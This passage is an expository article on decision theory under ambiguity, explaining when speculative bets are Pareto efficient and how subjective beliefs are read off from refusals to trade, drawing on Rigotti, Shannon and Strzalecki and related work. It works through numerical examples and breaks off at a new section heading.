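# Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki on subjective beliefs and speculative trade

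## When should people with nothing to insure bet against each other?

Speculative trade is trade motivated by different opinions about the future. A farmer who insures a crop removes an existing risk, while two friends who bet on an election create one. Economists ask when bets like the friends' can benefit everyone who takes part, partly because the answer would let them infer people's beliefs from the trades they make or refuse. *Subjective Beliefs and ex ante Trade* (Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki, 2008) answers this question for a wide class of preferences, including those of people who are unsure which probabilities are right. "Ex ante" means that the trade takes place before anyone receives private information. When nobody bears any risk initially, betting is inefficient exactly when at least one probability distribution fits everyone's beliefs.

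### The exchange economy

The model has one good, money, and one uncertain matter with finitely many possible outcomes, called *states*. An *act* lists a money payoff for each state, such as 120 if the incumbent wins and 80 if the challenger does. A *constant act* pays the same in every state. A group divides a total amount of money among its members, each of whom holds an act. The total is the same in every state, a condition economists call *no aggregate uncertainty*.

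Assuming a fixed total isolates betting. If a drought would destroy a tenth of the harvest, somebody has to eat less in the drought, and trade can determine who. With a fixed total, nobody has to bear risk, because the group can always choose a *full insurance allocation*, in which each person gets a constant act. If the group starts from such an allocation and a trade then gives somebody more in one state than in another, other members must take the opposite exposure, because the total cannot change. The trade offsets no existing risk, so it can only be a bet.

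A division is *Pareto optimal* when no feasible change makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No full insurance allocation improves on another in this sense, because moving from one to another gives money to some people and takes it from others. So a full insurance allocation is Pareto optimal unless some risky division improves on it, in which case people should bet.

### What expected utility implies

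In the standard theory, each person assigns a single probability p to each state, has a utility function u for money, and values an act by its expected utility, the sum over all states of p × u(payoff). A strictly risk-averse person has a strictly concave u, meaning that each extra unit of money adds less utility than the one before. This person therefore prefers a gamble's average payoff for certain to the gamble itself. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi (2018), in *Risk Sharing in the Small and in the Large*, treat it as well understood that, in an economy without aggregate uncertainty, strictly risk-averse people of this kind bet if and only if their probabilities differ.

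If everyone has the same probabilities, no division in which somebody bears risk is Pareto optimal. The group could instead give each person the expected value of their act for certain, since these expected values add up to the fixed total. Everyone who bore risk would be strictly better off, and nobody else would lose.

Suppose two people hold constant acts but disagree about how likely two states are. Each has the same money in both states, so an extra unit is worth the same utility in either, and whether they accept a small bet depends only on the probabilities they assign. If A gives state 1 probability 0.6, A will risk up to 1.50 in state 2 for each 1.00 won in state 1, provided the amounts are small. If B gives state 1 probability 0.4, B will take the other side for anything above about 0.67, so both will accept a small bet at any rate between 0.67 and 1.50.

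Suppose A and B each hold 100 and have logarithmic utility, u(x) = ln x. A thinks state 1 has probability 0.6, and B thinks it has probability 0.4. They agree that B pays A 20 in state 1 and A pays B 20 in state 2, which leaves A with (120, 80) and B with (80, 120). A's expected utility is then 0.6 ln 120 + 0.4 ln 80, about 4.625, compared with ln 100, about 4.605, without the bet. The bet's *certainty equivalent*, the sure sum A would find equally good, is therefore about 102. By symmetry, it is the same for B. They should stop at 20, because an extra unit would then add to A's expected utility at the same rate in state 1 (0.6/120 = 0.005) as in state 2 (0.4/80 = 0.005). The same is true for B, so no further exchange helps both.

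The pair still owns 200 whatever happens, so it is not obvious what they have gained. A gains expected utility only if the probability of state 1 is above roughly 0.55, and B only if it is below roughly 0.45, so no single probability makes the bet good for both. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues more generally that a Pareto improvement is a weaker reason to recommend a trade when people's beliefs differ than when they agree. Throughout this literature, saying that people "should bet" therefore means only that each would want to, judging by their own beliefs.

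### Why so few bets?

In this benchmark, any disagreement produces a bet. In *Sharing Beliefs* (1999, published in *Econometrica* in 2000), Billot, Chateauneuf and colleagues found this hard to reconcile with ordinary life. Many uncertain events leave total wealth unchanged, and people hold different opinions about them. If each difference of opinion is an unused opportunity for mutual gain, there ought to be far more betting than there is. Billot and colleagues took the rarity of bets as evidence against the theory that each person has one definite probability for every event, rather than as evidence that people who do not bet agree with each other.

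Their evidence was an everyday observation without supporting data, and the fees and inconvenience of arranging a bet partly explain it. If A and B gave state 1 probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, their best bet at even odds would have a stake of 2 and would raise each certainty equivalent by about two hundredths of a unit on a holding of 100. Almost any fee or inconvenience would outweigh that gain. In the range of the example, the gain grows roughly with the square of the disagreement, so fees and inconvenience are a good explanation for the absence of bets on small disagreements but a poor one for large disagreements. The puzzle is why people who disagree as much as A and B do in the example, or more, still don't bet.

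*Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) restates the difficulty in terms of preferences. In subjective expected utility, a person's probabilities are derived from their preferences, which vary between people, so betting would be rare only if preferences were implausibly similar. In the paper's own model, everybody has the same probabilities, but one person distorts them when evaluating a gamble, for instance by giving extra weight to extreme gains and losses. For some distortions, the Pareto optimal divisions then include bets, even though nobody disagrees about the underlying odds. This gives another reason for people to bet, but it does little to explain why people who do disagree abstain from betting.

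### Two urns

The explanation that Billot and colleagues favoured starts from a thought experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) by Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation. The reader faces two urns, each containing 100 balls. Urn II holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn I holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio, with anything from 0 to 100 red. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn pays $100, and a wrong one pays nothing.

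Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred Urn II to Urn I for a bet on red and also for a bet on black. No probabilities fit these answers. Preferring Urn II for red implies that red is less likely in Urn I than in Urn II, where its chance is one half. Preferring Urn II for black implies that black's chance in Urn I is also below one half, but the chances of red and black in Urn I must sum to one.

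Ellsberg collected the answers informally, but cited a nearly identical experiment by the economist John Chipman as strong support. He also reported that many sensible people, including the statistician L. J. Savage, kept to their choices after he showed them that those choices violated Savage's axioms. This matters for the betting puzzle because it suggests that the pattern is more than a mistake people would correct on reflection.

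The urns differ in the quality of the information about the odds, which Ellsberg called its *ambiguity*. The word now means uncertainty about which probabilities are right. In a companion example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Ellsberg wrote down every distribution compatible with that description. They all give red a probability of one third and can split the remaining two thirds between black and yellow in any way. A person in that position knows enough to exclude many distributions but too little to pick one.

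The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a decision rule. The person has a *set of priors*, the probability distributions that he or she takes into account. Under *maxmin expected utility* the person computes the expected utility of an act under each prior in the set, and values the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = the minimum, over all p in the set P, of the expected utility of f under p.

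If the set for Urn I contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on either red or black is worth as much as a 0.4 chance of the prize. Either bet on Urn II is worth a 0.5 chance. This produces Ellsberg's typical answers, which are indifference between the colors in each urn and a preference for betting on Urn II. The pessimism applies to probabilities, not payoffs. Someone who looked only at the worst payoff would see $0 in every bet and have no reason to prefer either urn.

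In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) derived the rule from axioms about choice. The central axiom, a weaker form of the usual independence axiom, requires that a preference between two acts stay the same when one mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same constant act. Mixing with a risky act may reverse the preference, because a risky act can offset the uncertainty in one of the two but not in the other. Unless the person is indifferent among all acts, their choices determine a unique convex set of priors.

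### Sharing one prior

A maxmin person who holds a constant act judges a bet on state 1 by the lowest probability of state 1 in their set of priors, and a bet against state 1 by the highest. If the odds imply a probability between these two, the person wants neither side of the bet.

Now suppose A and B each allow a margin of doubt on either side of their earlier estimate. With a margin of 0.05, A's probabilities for state 1 run from 0.55 to 0.65 and B's from 0.35 to 0.45. They still bet, but at even odds the best stake drops from 20 to 10, and their certainty equivalents drop from about 102 to about 100.5. At a margin of 0.10, the two ranges touch at 0.5 and the best stake is zero. At 0.15, the ranges overlap between 0.45 and 0.55. A would now risk at most 0.82 in state 2 for each 1.00 won in state 1, but B would want at least 1.22 to take the other side, so no bet is acceptable to both,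 even though their central estimates are still 0.6 and 0.4.

Billot and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. They assumed that each person has a smooth, strictly increasing and strictly concave utility function, and a closed convex set of priors, each of which gives every state a positive probability. (A set is convex when it contains every average of its members.) Under these conditions four statements are equivalent:

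- Some full insurance allocation in which everyone gets a positive amount is Pareto optimal.
- Every Pareto optimal allocation is a full insurance allocation.
- Every full insurance allocation is Pareto optimal.
- At least one probability distribution belongs to everybody's set of priors.

The first three statements together mean that whether a group has reason to bet doesn't depend on how wealth is divided, as long as everyone has some. In the special case of expected utility, each person's set contains a single prior, so sharing a prior means having identical probabilities. Earlier work had shown that a shared prior rules out betting. The new result was the converse, that a mutually beneficial bet always exists when there is no shared prior.

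To rule out a mutually beneficial bet, the whole group must share at least one prior, and overlap between each pair is not enough. With three states, probability distributions can be drawn as points in a plane. Suppose three people's sets of priors are the three sides of a triangle in that plane. Any two sides meet at a corner, so no two of these people can find a bet that suits them both. But no point lies on all three sides, so by the theorem there is a three-way bet that benefits everyone.

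People who each hold a single probability either agree completely or disagree enough to bet. When people hold sets of priors, there is also what Billot and colleagues call a "grey area" between agreeing and disagreeing, where their sets differ but overlap. A and B are in this area once the margin of doubt reaches 0.10. They would describe the odds differently, but there is no price at which both would be willing to bet.

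Ambiguity can suppress bets even when opinions are far apart, which no amount of risk aversion can do in the benchmark. This does not establish that ambiguity is what keeps actual people from betting. Wide enough sets of priors would account for any missing bet, so the explanation has content only if we can learn about the sets from another source, such as choices between urns. Billot and colleagues said they were not trying to explain the full complexity of betting behaviour.

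### One result for many models

Maxmin expected utility is one of several models of how people face ambiguity, and the no-betting condition takes a different form in each. In Choquet expected utility, a person attaches weights to events that need not add up as probabilities do. When the weights are convex, which expresses aversion to ambiguity, the condition is that some probability distribution gives every event at least the weight each person attaches to it. In Truman Bewley's model, a person has a set of priors and leaves the status quo only for something better under every one of them. Billot and colleagues remarked that their proof carries over to this model. With variational preferences, a person considers many distributions and penalises the less plausible ones. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) restates the condition for this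 case as a requirement that the sets of distributions people find most plausible overlap.

These statements are clearly similar, but each depends on how its own model represents belief. One model uses a set of priors and another uses a system of weights, and a market may well contain people who follow different models. Proving the result separately for each model, and then for each mixture of models, would be a poor way to establish what looks like a single fact.

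Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki wanted a single proof of the condition for efficient betting, instead of one for each model of preferences. They needed a definition of belief that did not depend on a particular formula, so they based it on market behaviour. Roughly, a person's beliefs are the prices at which that person would not trade away from a given act. The definition applies to *convex preferences*, under which the state-by-state average of two acts is never worse than the worse of the two. Many of the models that economists use for ambiguity have this property. The definition let them derive the condition from the fundamental welfare theorems, the standard results that connect market equilibrium with Pareto optimality, and apply it to an economy that includes both a maxmin trader and a trader with variational preferences.

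## How can beliefs be read off from a refusal to trade?

Suppose a market sells a contract for each state that pays 1 if the state occurs and nothing otherwise. Anyone who buys one of each contract is certain to receive 1, so the prices should add up to 1. Prices that are never negative and add up to 1 have the same form as probabilities, which is why Rigotti and colleagues could treat the prices at which a person would not trade as that person's beliefs.

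Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, traces the idea to the economist Menahem Yaari. In *Some remarks on measures of risk aversion and on their uses* (1969), Yaari studied how risk aversion changes with wealth, and described gambles by what they pay in each state. An observer can then infer a person's probabilities from the terms on which that person accepts small bets, without assuming any probabilities at the start.

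### From four axioms to a probability

The definition applies to anyone whose ranking of acts satisfies four axioms:

- The ranking is complete and transitive. The person can compare any two acts, and if f is at least as good as g and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
- It is continuous, so a tiny change in payoffs never makes an act jump in the ranking.
- It is monotone, so more money in every state is better.
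- It is convex, in the sense defined earlier: averaging two acts never produces something worse than both.

Martins-da-Rocha (2010), in *Interim efficiency with MEU-preferences*, showed how to derive a probability distribution from these axioms, though none of them mentions probability. By convexity, the acts that a person prefers to f form a set without dents or holes, and f lies outside it. A standard theorem of geometry guarantees a flat surface through f (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three) with all the preferred acts on one side. The surface's equation has one coefficient for each state. No coefficient can be negative, because adding money in every state always gives an act on the preferred side, even if nearly all the money goes to a single state. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives a probability distribution, so the person has at least one belief at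 every act.

### The definition and its geometry

Write p·f for the expected payoff of act f under the distribution p, in money and not in utility. The set of subjective beliefs at f is

π(f) = { p : p·g ≥ p·f for every act g that is at least as good as f }.

If p is a list of prices, this means everything the person likes as much as f costs at least as much as f. Ghirardato and Siniscalchi offer another reading. In theirs, an adviser cares only about expected payoffs and calculates them using the distribution p. Then p is a belief at f if the adviser would never object to an exchange that the person is willing to make from f.

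With two states, the definition can be drawn on a diagram with the payoff in state 1 on the horizontal axis and the payoff in state 2 on the vertical axis. Constant acts lie on the diagonal. An indifference curve joins acts that a person finds equally good, and each belief at f corresponds to a straight line that touches the curve at f without crossing it. If the belief gives state 1 probability p, the line has slope −p/(1 − p).

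If the curve is smooth at f, only the tangent qualifies, so the person has one belief there. In the earlier example, A has logarithmic utility, gives state 1 probability 0.6 and holds 100 in each state. The slope of A's curve at that point is −1.5, which corresponds to a belief of 0.6.

Now let A be a maxmin person whose priors for state 1 run from 0.45 to 0.75. A judges a bet on state 1 by the probability 0.45 and a bet against it by 0.75, so the curve has a kink on the diagonal, with a slope of about −0.82 on one side and −3 on the other. Any line through the kink with a slope between these two touches the curve without crossing it, so A's beliefs are all the probabilities from 0.45 to 0.75.

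Away from the diagonal, the slope also depends on how much an extra unit of money is worth in each state. An expected-utility person with probabilities p and utility u has a single belief at f, proportional to p(s) × u′(f(s)), where u′ is marginal utility. After the earlier bet with B, the expected-utility version of A holds (120, 80) and values an extra unit of money equally in both states, so A's belief at that act is 0.5, though A still assigns state 1 probability 0.6. B's belief after the bet is also 0.5.

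### Refusals and acceptances

The definition refers to a person's whole ranking of acts, which cannot be observed in any market. Galanis restates two versions of it from the 2008 article that use only trading behaviour.

In one version, based on refusals to trade, a distribution p belongs to the set of beliefs if a person who holds f and can trade at prices p finds nothing better than f among the acts that cost the same. This means the person's net demand at those prices is zero.

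It matters whether the person can choose the size of the trade, because someone may refuse a large bet at odds they like. Suppose A, in the expected-utility version, is offered a bet that turns (100, 100) into (160, 40). By A's own probabilities the expected payoff rises to 112, but A refuses because the risk is too great. The expected utility of the bet, 0.6 ln 160 + 0.4 ln 40, is about 4.52, less than the 4.61 from keeping 100. An observer who concluded that A found even odds unattractive would be wrong, since A would accept a third of the same bet and hold (120, 80). Galanis therefore says that f is *revealed preferred* to g only if the person likes f at least as much as every mixture of f and g. For strictly positive acts, this holds exactly when g costs no more than f at one of the prices in the person's set of beliefs.

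The other version uses the trades a person accepts. It considers every closed, convex set of distributions such that, whenever a trade raises the expected payoff under every distribution in the set, the person strictly prefers to make some small fraction of that trade. The person's beliefs are the distributions that belong to all such sets. For the maxmin version of A, a bet that wins 1.00 in state 1 and loses 0.70 in state 2 has a positive expected payoff for every probability of state 1 from 0.45 to 0.75, so A will take a little of it. If the loss is 1.00 instead, the expected payoff is negative at 0.45, and A will take none.

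Martins-da-Rocha proves the link between beliefs and accepted trades. If a person who holds a strictly positive act f prefers to add the trade t, then t has a positive expected payoff under every belief at f. Conversely, suppose t has a positive expected payoff under every belief at f, but the person wants no fraction of it. Then a flat surface through f would separate the preferred acts from the acts the person could reach by making part of the trade. The coefficients of that surface, scaled to sum to one, would be a belief at f under which t has an expected payoff of zero or less, which contradicts the assumption.

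Rigotti and colleagues proved that all three definitions give the same set when f is strictly positive, meaning that it pays something in every state. The sets can differ when an act pays zero in some state. Take a person who cares only about expected payoffs, gives state 1 probability 0.6, and holds 100 in state 1 and nothing in state 2. At any positive price below 0.6, this person would like to buy more state-1 money but has no state-2 money to pay with. The refusals would then suggest a wide range of beliefs, even though they result from the lack of state-2 money.

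### Beliefs at a constant act

The theorem about betting concerns people who start without risk, so beliefs at constant acts matter most. The table gives these beliefs for five models when utility u is increasing, concave and differentiable. In each row, p·u(f) is the expected utility of f under p.

| Preferences | Value of act f | Beliefs at a constant act |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | p·u(f) | p alone |
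| Maxmin expected utility | minimum of p·u(f) over the set of priors P | every p in P |
| Variational | minimum of p·u(f) + c(p) over all p | every p with c(p) = 0 |
| Confidence | minimum of p·u(f)/k(p) over all p with k(p) ≥ a | every p with k(p) = 1 |
| Smooth ambiguity | μ-average of φ(p·u(f)) | the μ-average of p |

With maxmin preferences, every prior in P is a belief at the constant act x. Let p be a prior in P, and let g be any act at least as good as x. The lowest expected utility of g over P is at least u(x), so p·u(g) ≥ u(x). Because u is concave, u(p·g) ≥ p·u(g). Therefore p·g ≥ x, which makes p a belief at x.

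If a distribution q lies outside P, then some trade loses money on average under q but makes money on average under every prior in P, because P is closed and convex. Utility is nearly linear over small changes in wealth, so a small enough fraction of this trade raises expected utility under every prior in P. The person prefers the result to x, yet its expected payoff under q is less than x, so q is not a belief at x.

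At an act that is not constant, the beliefs come only from the priors that give the act its lowest expected utility, which Martins-da-Rocha calls *active*. Each active prior is reweighted by marginal utility, as in the expected-utility case. At a constant act, every prior gives the same expected utility, so all of them are active. Marginal utility is also the same in every state, so the reweighting changes nothing.

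In the variational model, c(p) is the penalty on a distribution p, and it is zero for the most plausible distributions. A constant act has expected utility u(x) under any distribution, so the minimum falls where the penalty is zero. Maxmin expected utility is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside P and infinite outside it. The multiplier model of the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, another special case, penalises every departure from one reference distribution, which is therefore the only belief at a constant act.

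The confidence model assigns each distribution p a degree of confidence k(p) between 0 and 1, excludes distributions whose confidence is below a threshold a, and divides expected utility under each of the rest by k(p). For a constant act x with positive utility u(x), u(x)/k(p) is lowest where k(p) = 1. In both models, a person may consider many distributions when evaluating a risky act and still have only a few beliefs, or just one, at a constant act.

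### Why smooth ambiguity aversion leaves one price

In the smooth ambiguity model, a person considers several distributions and gives each a weight μ. The person computes the expected utility of an act under each distribution, transforms the results with an increasing function φ, and takes their weighted average. A concave φ expresses aversion to ambiguity because it makes the person dislike acts whose expected utility varies across distributions.

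An extra unit of money in state s raises the value of an act f at the rate

μ-average of [ φ′(p·u(f)) × p(s) ] × u′(f(s)).

At a constant act x, every distribution gives the same expected utility, u(x). The factors φ′(u(x)) and u′(x) are therefore the same for all distributions and states, and they cancel when the rates are scaled to sum to one, leaving the μ-average of p(s). The indifference curve has no kink at x, so the person's only belief there is the average distribution, however strongly φ is curved.

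Suppose a person holds 100, has logarithmic utility, and thinks the probability of state 1 is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. A contract on state 1 costs 0.49. If the person were indifferent to ambiguity, they would buy about four contracts. If they are markedly averse to ambiguity, with φ(v) = −e^(−25v), they buy about two. Greater aversion reduces the purchase further but never to zero. A maxmin person with priors from 0.4 to 0.6 would buy none.

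The reason is the same as for ordinary risk aversion. If a person starts from a constant act, the disadvantage of a small bet grows with the square of the stake, while the gain from a favourable price grows in proportion to the stake. The gain is therefore larger when the stake is small enough.

This limits the explanation that Billot and colleagues favoured for why people don't bet. Ambiguity aversion by itself does not create a range of prices at which a person refuses to trade. Such a range appears only if the person's beliefs at a constant act include several distributions, as in the maxmin model. Two people with smooth preferences whose average probabilities for an event are 0.6 and 0.4 will want to bet with each other, however much they dislike ambiguity. The stakes may be so small that a modest fee would stop them, but the fee would then be part of the reason they don't bet.

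### The same beliefs at every level of wealth

None of the beliefs in the table depends on x. The four axioms do not guarantee this, so Rigotti and colleagues added another, *translation invariance at certainty*. As Ghirardato and Siniscalchi restate it, if a person who holds a constant act is willing to make some positive multiple of a trade, they must also be willing to make some positive multiple of it at any other constant act. The multiple may differ, so a richer person can make larger bets, but a change in wealth cannot make a bet that is worth taking on a small scale unacceptable at every scale.

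Ghirardato and Siniscalchi give a short proof that the axiom implies beliefs are the same at every constant act. Let p be a belief at the constant act x, and let g be at least as good as another constant act y. The trade g − y is acceptable at y, so by the axiom some positive multiple of it is acceptable at x. Since p is a belief at x, that multiple has an expected payoff of at least zero under p, so p·g ≥ y. Therefore p is also a belief at y. Exchanging x and y completes the proof.

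They also note that the axiom is sufficient for constant beliefs but not necessary. For example, an expected-utility maximizer might be risk-neutral above a wealth of 50 and risk-averse below it. They would accept a fair bet at a wealth of 100 and refuse every multiple of it at 30, even though their probabilities are the same at both levels.

Beliefs do change with wealth for a person who values acts by

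½ log f(s1) + ½ √f(s2).

This ranking satisfies the four axioms on strictly positive acts, but the value of money differs between states. At a constant act x, extra money adds value at a rate of 1/(2x) in s1 and 1/(4√x) in s2. Scaling these rates to sum to one gives a belief in s1 of 2/(2 + √x), which is 1/2 at x = 4 and 1/3 at x = 16. A trade that wins 1.00 in s1 and loses 0.70 in s2 is therefore worth making on a small scale at a wealth of 4, but not at any scale at a wealth of 16. Two people who both rank acts this way, one with a wealth of 4 and the other with 16, would both gain from a small bet at any price for s1 between 1/3 and 1/2.

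### Are they beliefs?

Galanis (2021), in *Speculative trade and the value of public information*, warns against confusing subjective beliefs with the probabilities in a utility formula, because subjective beliefs vary with the act. They can also fall outside the set of priors. Suppose the maxmin version of A, with priors for state 1 from 0.45 to 0.75, holds 110 in state 1 and 90 in state 2. The only active prior is 0.45, and reweighting it by marginal utility gives a belief of about 0.40. This is the price at which A would keep that act, although A does not consider 0.40 a possible probability of state 1.

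Ghirardato and Siniscalchi call the same objects "supporting probabilities". They assume less about preferences than Rigotti and colleagues did, and they expected some readers to object to the word "belief" under those weaker assumptions. Their term is generally safer because it describes what the definition gives at any act. "Belief" is more apt at a constant act, provided that money is worth the same in every state, because marginal utility then doesn't affect the probabilities.

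Even at a constant act, the belief read off from a refusal to trade may leave out much of what a person thinks. Suppose one person knows that an urn is half red, and another gives equal weight to its being 40 and 60 per cent red. If their preferences are smooth, they have the same belief at a constant act, but they would buy different numbers of contracts at a price of 0.49.

Galanis describes a broader notion, due to Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, that recovers the difference. It collects the beliefs at all acts, after removing the effect of marginal utility. If the second person held an act that paid far more on red than on black, the possibility of only 40 per cent red would dominate the evaluation, and the corrected belief would move towards 0.4. An act that paid far more on black would move it towards 0.6. Together, these beliefs cover the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6, but to find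 that range an observer would have to see how the person trades from very unequal positions.

When the value of money depends on the state, even complete trading data may not reveal what a person thinks is likely. The formula ½ log f(s1) + ½ √f(s2) seems to describe someone who considers the two states equally likely. But it equals 0.9 × (5/9) log f(s1) + 0.1 × 5√f(s2), which seems to describe someone who is 90 per cent sure of s1 and values money differently. Both descriptions rank all acts the same way and give the same prices, so we can't distinguish them by observing which trades the person accepts. The difference matters if we want to conclude from two people's refusal to bet that they agree about what is likely.

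## Why does one shared probability rule out betting, and when does the result fail?

For their theorem about betting, Rigotti and colleagues assumed that each person's ranking of acts is continuous, that more money in any one state makes an act strictly better, and that each person has the same beliefs at every constant act. They also assumed *strict convexity*, which means that the average of two different acts is strictly better than the worse of the two. If the total is the same in every state, the four statements that Billot and colleagues linked for maxmin preferences are also equivalent under these assumptions, with beliefs at constant acts in place of priors. If everyone shares at least one belief, the Pareto optimal allocations are exactly the full insurance allocations. If no belief is common to everyone, no full insurance allocation that gives everyone a positive amount is Pareto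 optimal.

### From a shared probability to full insurance

Suppose everyone's beliefs include the distribution p, and someone holds an act f that is not constant. Suppose this person could instead receive f's expected payoff under p, x = p·f, for certain. If f were at least as good as x, strict convexity would make the average of f and x strictly better than x. By continuity, this average would still be better than x after subtracting a tiny amount in every state, but its expected payoff under p would then be less than x. If p is a belief at x, this is a contradiction, because any act the person likes at least as much as x must have an expected payoff of at least x under p. So the person strictly prefers x to f.

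As under expected utility, the expected payoffs add up to the fixed total, so the group can make this offer to everyone. An allocation in which somebody bears risk is therefore never Pareto optimal.

Every full insurance allocation is therefore Pareto optimal. If one were not, some Pareto optimal allocation would improve on it. That allocation would also have to provide full insurance, but moving from one full insurance allocation to another always leaves somebody with less money.

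### From an efficient allocation to a shared probability

The converse uses the second welfare theorem, by which any Pareto optimal allocation has supporting prices when preferences are convex. At these prices, anything a person likes as much as their own share costs at least as much.

Suppose a Pareto optimal allocation gives each person i a constant amount xᵢ, and let w be the total. Consider the set of all state-by-state totals that the group could divide to make everyone strictly better off. This set is convex because each person's preferred acts form a convex set, and it does not contain w because the allocation is optimal. Some flat surface through w therefore has the whole set on one side. The surface's coefficients, scaled to sum to one, are a probability distribution p.

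To check that p is a belief of person i, let g be any act that i likes at least as much as xᵢ. Suppose i receives g, the others keep their constant amounts, and everyone gets a tiny extra sum in every state. Everyone is strictly better off, so the new total has an expected payoff of at least w under p. The extra sums can be as small as we like, and the other people's amounts cancel, so p·g ≥ xᵢ, which makes p a belief at xᵢ. The same argument applies to everyone, and each person's beliefs are the same at all constant acts, so p belongs to every person's set of beliefs.

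Billot and colleagues had proved this direction for maxmin preferences by constructing a bet from a theorem about separating several convex sets. The argument from prices does not use a set of priors, so it also covers a group whose members follow different models.

### People who cannot compare every pair of acts

Both steps assume that people can rank any two acts. Rigotti and Shannon (2005), in *Uncertainty and Risk in Financial Markets*, studied traders with Bewley's preferences, who cannot rank two acts when some of their priors favor one and some favor the other. Billot and colleagues pointed out that such a trader, starting from a constant act, accepts the same bets as a maxmin trader with the same priors. Full insurance is therefore still efficient exactly when all traders share at least one prior.

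However, a risky allocation may now also be efficient. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility both have priors for state 1 from 0.4 to 0.6, and they hold (110, 90) and (90, 110). They would not have made this bet if each had started with 100, but they cannot agree to cancel it either, because under the prior 0.6 the first person's expected utility is 4.620, more than the 4.605 from a certain 100. They cannot agree on any other exchange, because the first person values an extra unit equally in both states under the prior 0.55, and the second does under 0.45, so no exchange can raise both of these expected utilities.

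The result also depends on what people can do besides trade. Chambers and Melkonyan (2018), in *Incomplete Preferences and Equilibrium in Contingent Markets*, found that people with incomplete preferences are likely to bet if they have access to convex choice sets, unlike in models where they can only exchange endowments.

### The same probabilities, with and without a bet

Nora and Omar each hold 100. Both have maxmin preferences, and their priors for state 1 run from 0.3 to 0.5 for Nora and from 0.4 to 0.6 for Omar. Nora buys contracts on state 1 only below 0.30 and sells them only above 0.50. Omar buys only below 0.40 and sells only above 0.60. There is no price at which one wants to buy and the other wants to sell. The theorem implies this because they share every probability from 0.4 to 0.5.

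Suppose instead that Nora and Omar have smooth ambiguity preferences, and each puts equal weight on the two ends of their range. Nora's only belief at a constant act is then the average, 0.4, and Omar's is 0.5. They have no belief in common, so they bet. With logarithmic utility and the same φ as in the earlier example, each wants to trade about ten contracts at a price of 0.45. Omar ends with 105.50 in state 1 and 95.50 in state 2, and Nora with 94.50 and 104.50. Without ambiguity aversion, they would trade about twenty contracts.

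To predict whether Nora and Omar will bet, we therefore need to know both which probabilities they take seriously and how they use them. The theorem also applies if Nora has maxmin preferences and Omar has smooth ones. In that case, they share the belief 0.5 and do not bet. If Omar's average rose to 0.55, they would bet at any price between 0.50 and 0.55.

### Three people who can only bet together

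Suppose the triangle described earlier has corners a = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), b = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and c = (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Rosa's set of priors is the segment from a to b, Sam's is the segment from b to c, and Tara's is the segment from c to a. All three have maxmin preferences.

Each pair shares a corner, which rules out a bet between any two of them, but the following trades suit all three:

| Person | Priors | Trade | Expected payoff under every prior |
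|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | a to b | (1, 1, −2) | 0.4 |
| Sam | b to c | (−2, 1, 1) | 0.4 |
| Tara | c to a | (1, −2, 1) | 0.4 |

The trades add up to zero in each state. If each person starts with 100 and has logarithmic utility, it is best to multiply the trades by 20. Rosa then has 120, 120 and 60 in the three states, which she finds as good as a certain 104.5, and the others gain equally.

Rosa is certain that state 3 has probability 0.2, Sam is certain that state 1 does, and Tara is certain that state 2 does. Each is unsure about the probabilities of the other two states. They cannot all be right, because the three probabilities would add up to only 0.6. Each person bets against the state whose probability they are sure of, so the ambiguity does not discourage them. Rosa's trade amounts to selling three contracts on state 3 for one third each. If every contract is priced at one third,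 all three people can make the trades they want, although none of them has (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) among their priors.

### How much convexity is necessary?

Ghirardato and Siniscalchi doubted that people's preferences are convex. They cited evidence that investors sometimes seek risk and that people sometimes seek ambiguity in insurance decisions. Someone with such preferences who already bears risk may want more of it.

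They replaced convexity with a condition on constant acts alone, *strict pseudoconcavity at certainty*. If the indifference curve is smooth at a constant act x, its slope there gives a probability distribution, and the condition requires the person to strictly prefer x to every other act with expected payoff x under that distribution. Away from constant acts, the curve may bend either way. With this condition and constant beliefs, all four statements are still equivalent. The proof replaces the second welfare theorem with the result that people's indifference surfaces share a slope at any efficient allocation where everyone has a positive amount in each state, even if the surfaces are not convex.

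One of their examples is a person who values an act f by g(p·u(f)) + g(p·f), where p is the person's probability distribution, g is increasing, and u is increasing and strictly concave. Replacing a risky act with its expected payoff raises the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so this person always prefers the sure amount. For some choices of g and u, though, the average of two acts can be worse than both. A group of such people will bet if and only if their distributions differ.

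The result needs some condition like strict convexity. Two people who care only about expected payoffs and have the same probabilities have convex preferences, but not strictly convex ones. Betting neither helps nor hurts them, so every division is Pareto optimal, including the risky ones.

A person may also refuse small bets at a given price but accept a large one. In a variant of another example from Ghirardato and Siniscalchi, a person values an act at the larger of (½√f(s₁) + ½√f(s₂))² and 5 plus the lowest expected payoff when the probability of s₁ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A certain 100 is therefore worth 105. Starting from that 100, the person refuses to buy a few contracts on s₁ at a price of one third, because the valuation allows for a probability as low as 0.3. But buying 150 contracts gives (200, 50), which is worth 112.5. A seller who cares only about expected payoffs and gives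 s₁ a probability of one third loses nothing by agreeing. Full insurance is then inefficient, though an observer who offered only small bets at that price would see this person refuse them all.

The result also depends on constant beliefs. The two people who rank acts by ½ log f(s₁) + ½ √f(s₂) bet when one holds 4 and the other 16, but if each held 10, they would share a belief and the allocation would be efficient. So without constant beliefs, the efficiency of one full insurance allocation doesn't imply that the others are efficient, and Ghirardato and Siniscalchi's theorem requires a shared probability at every one of them.

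### People who distort probabilities

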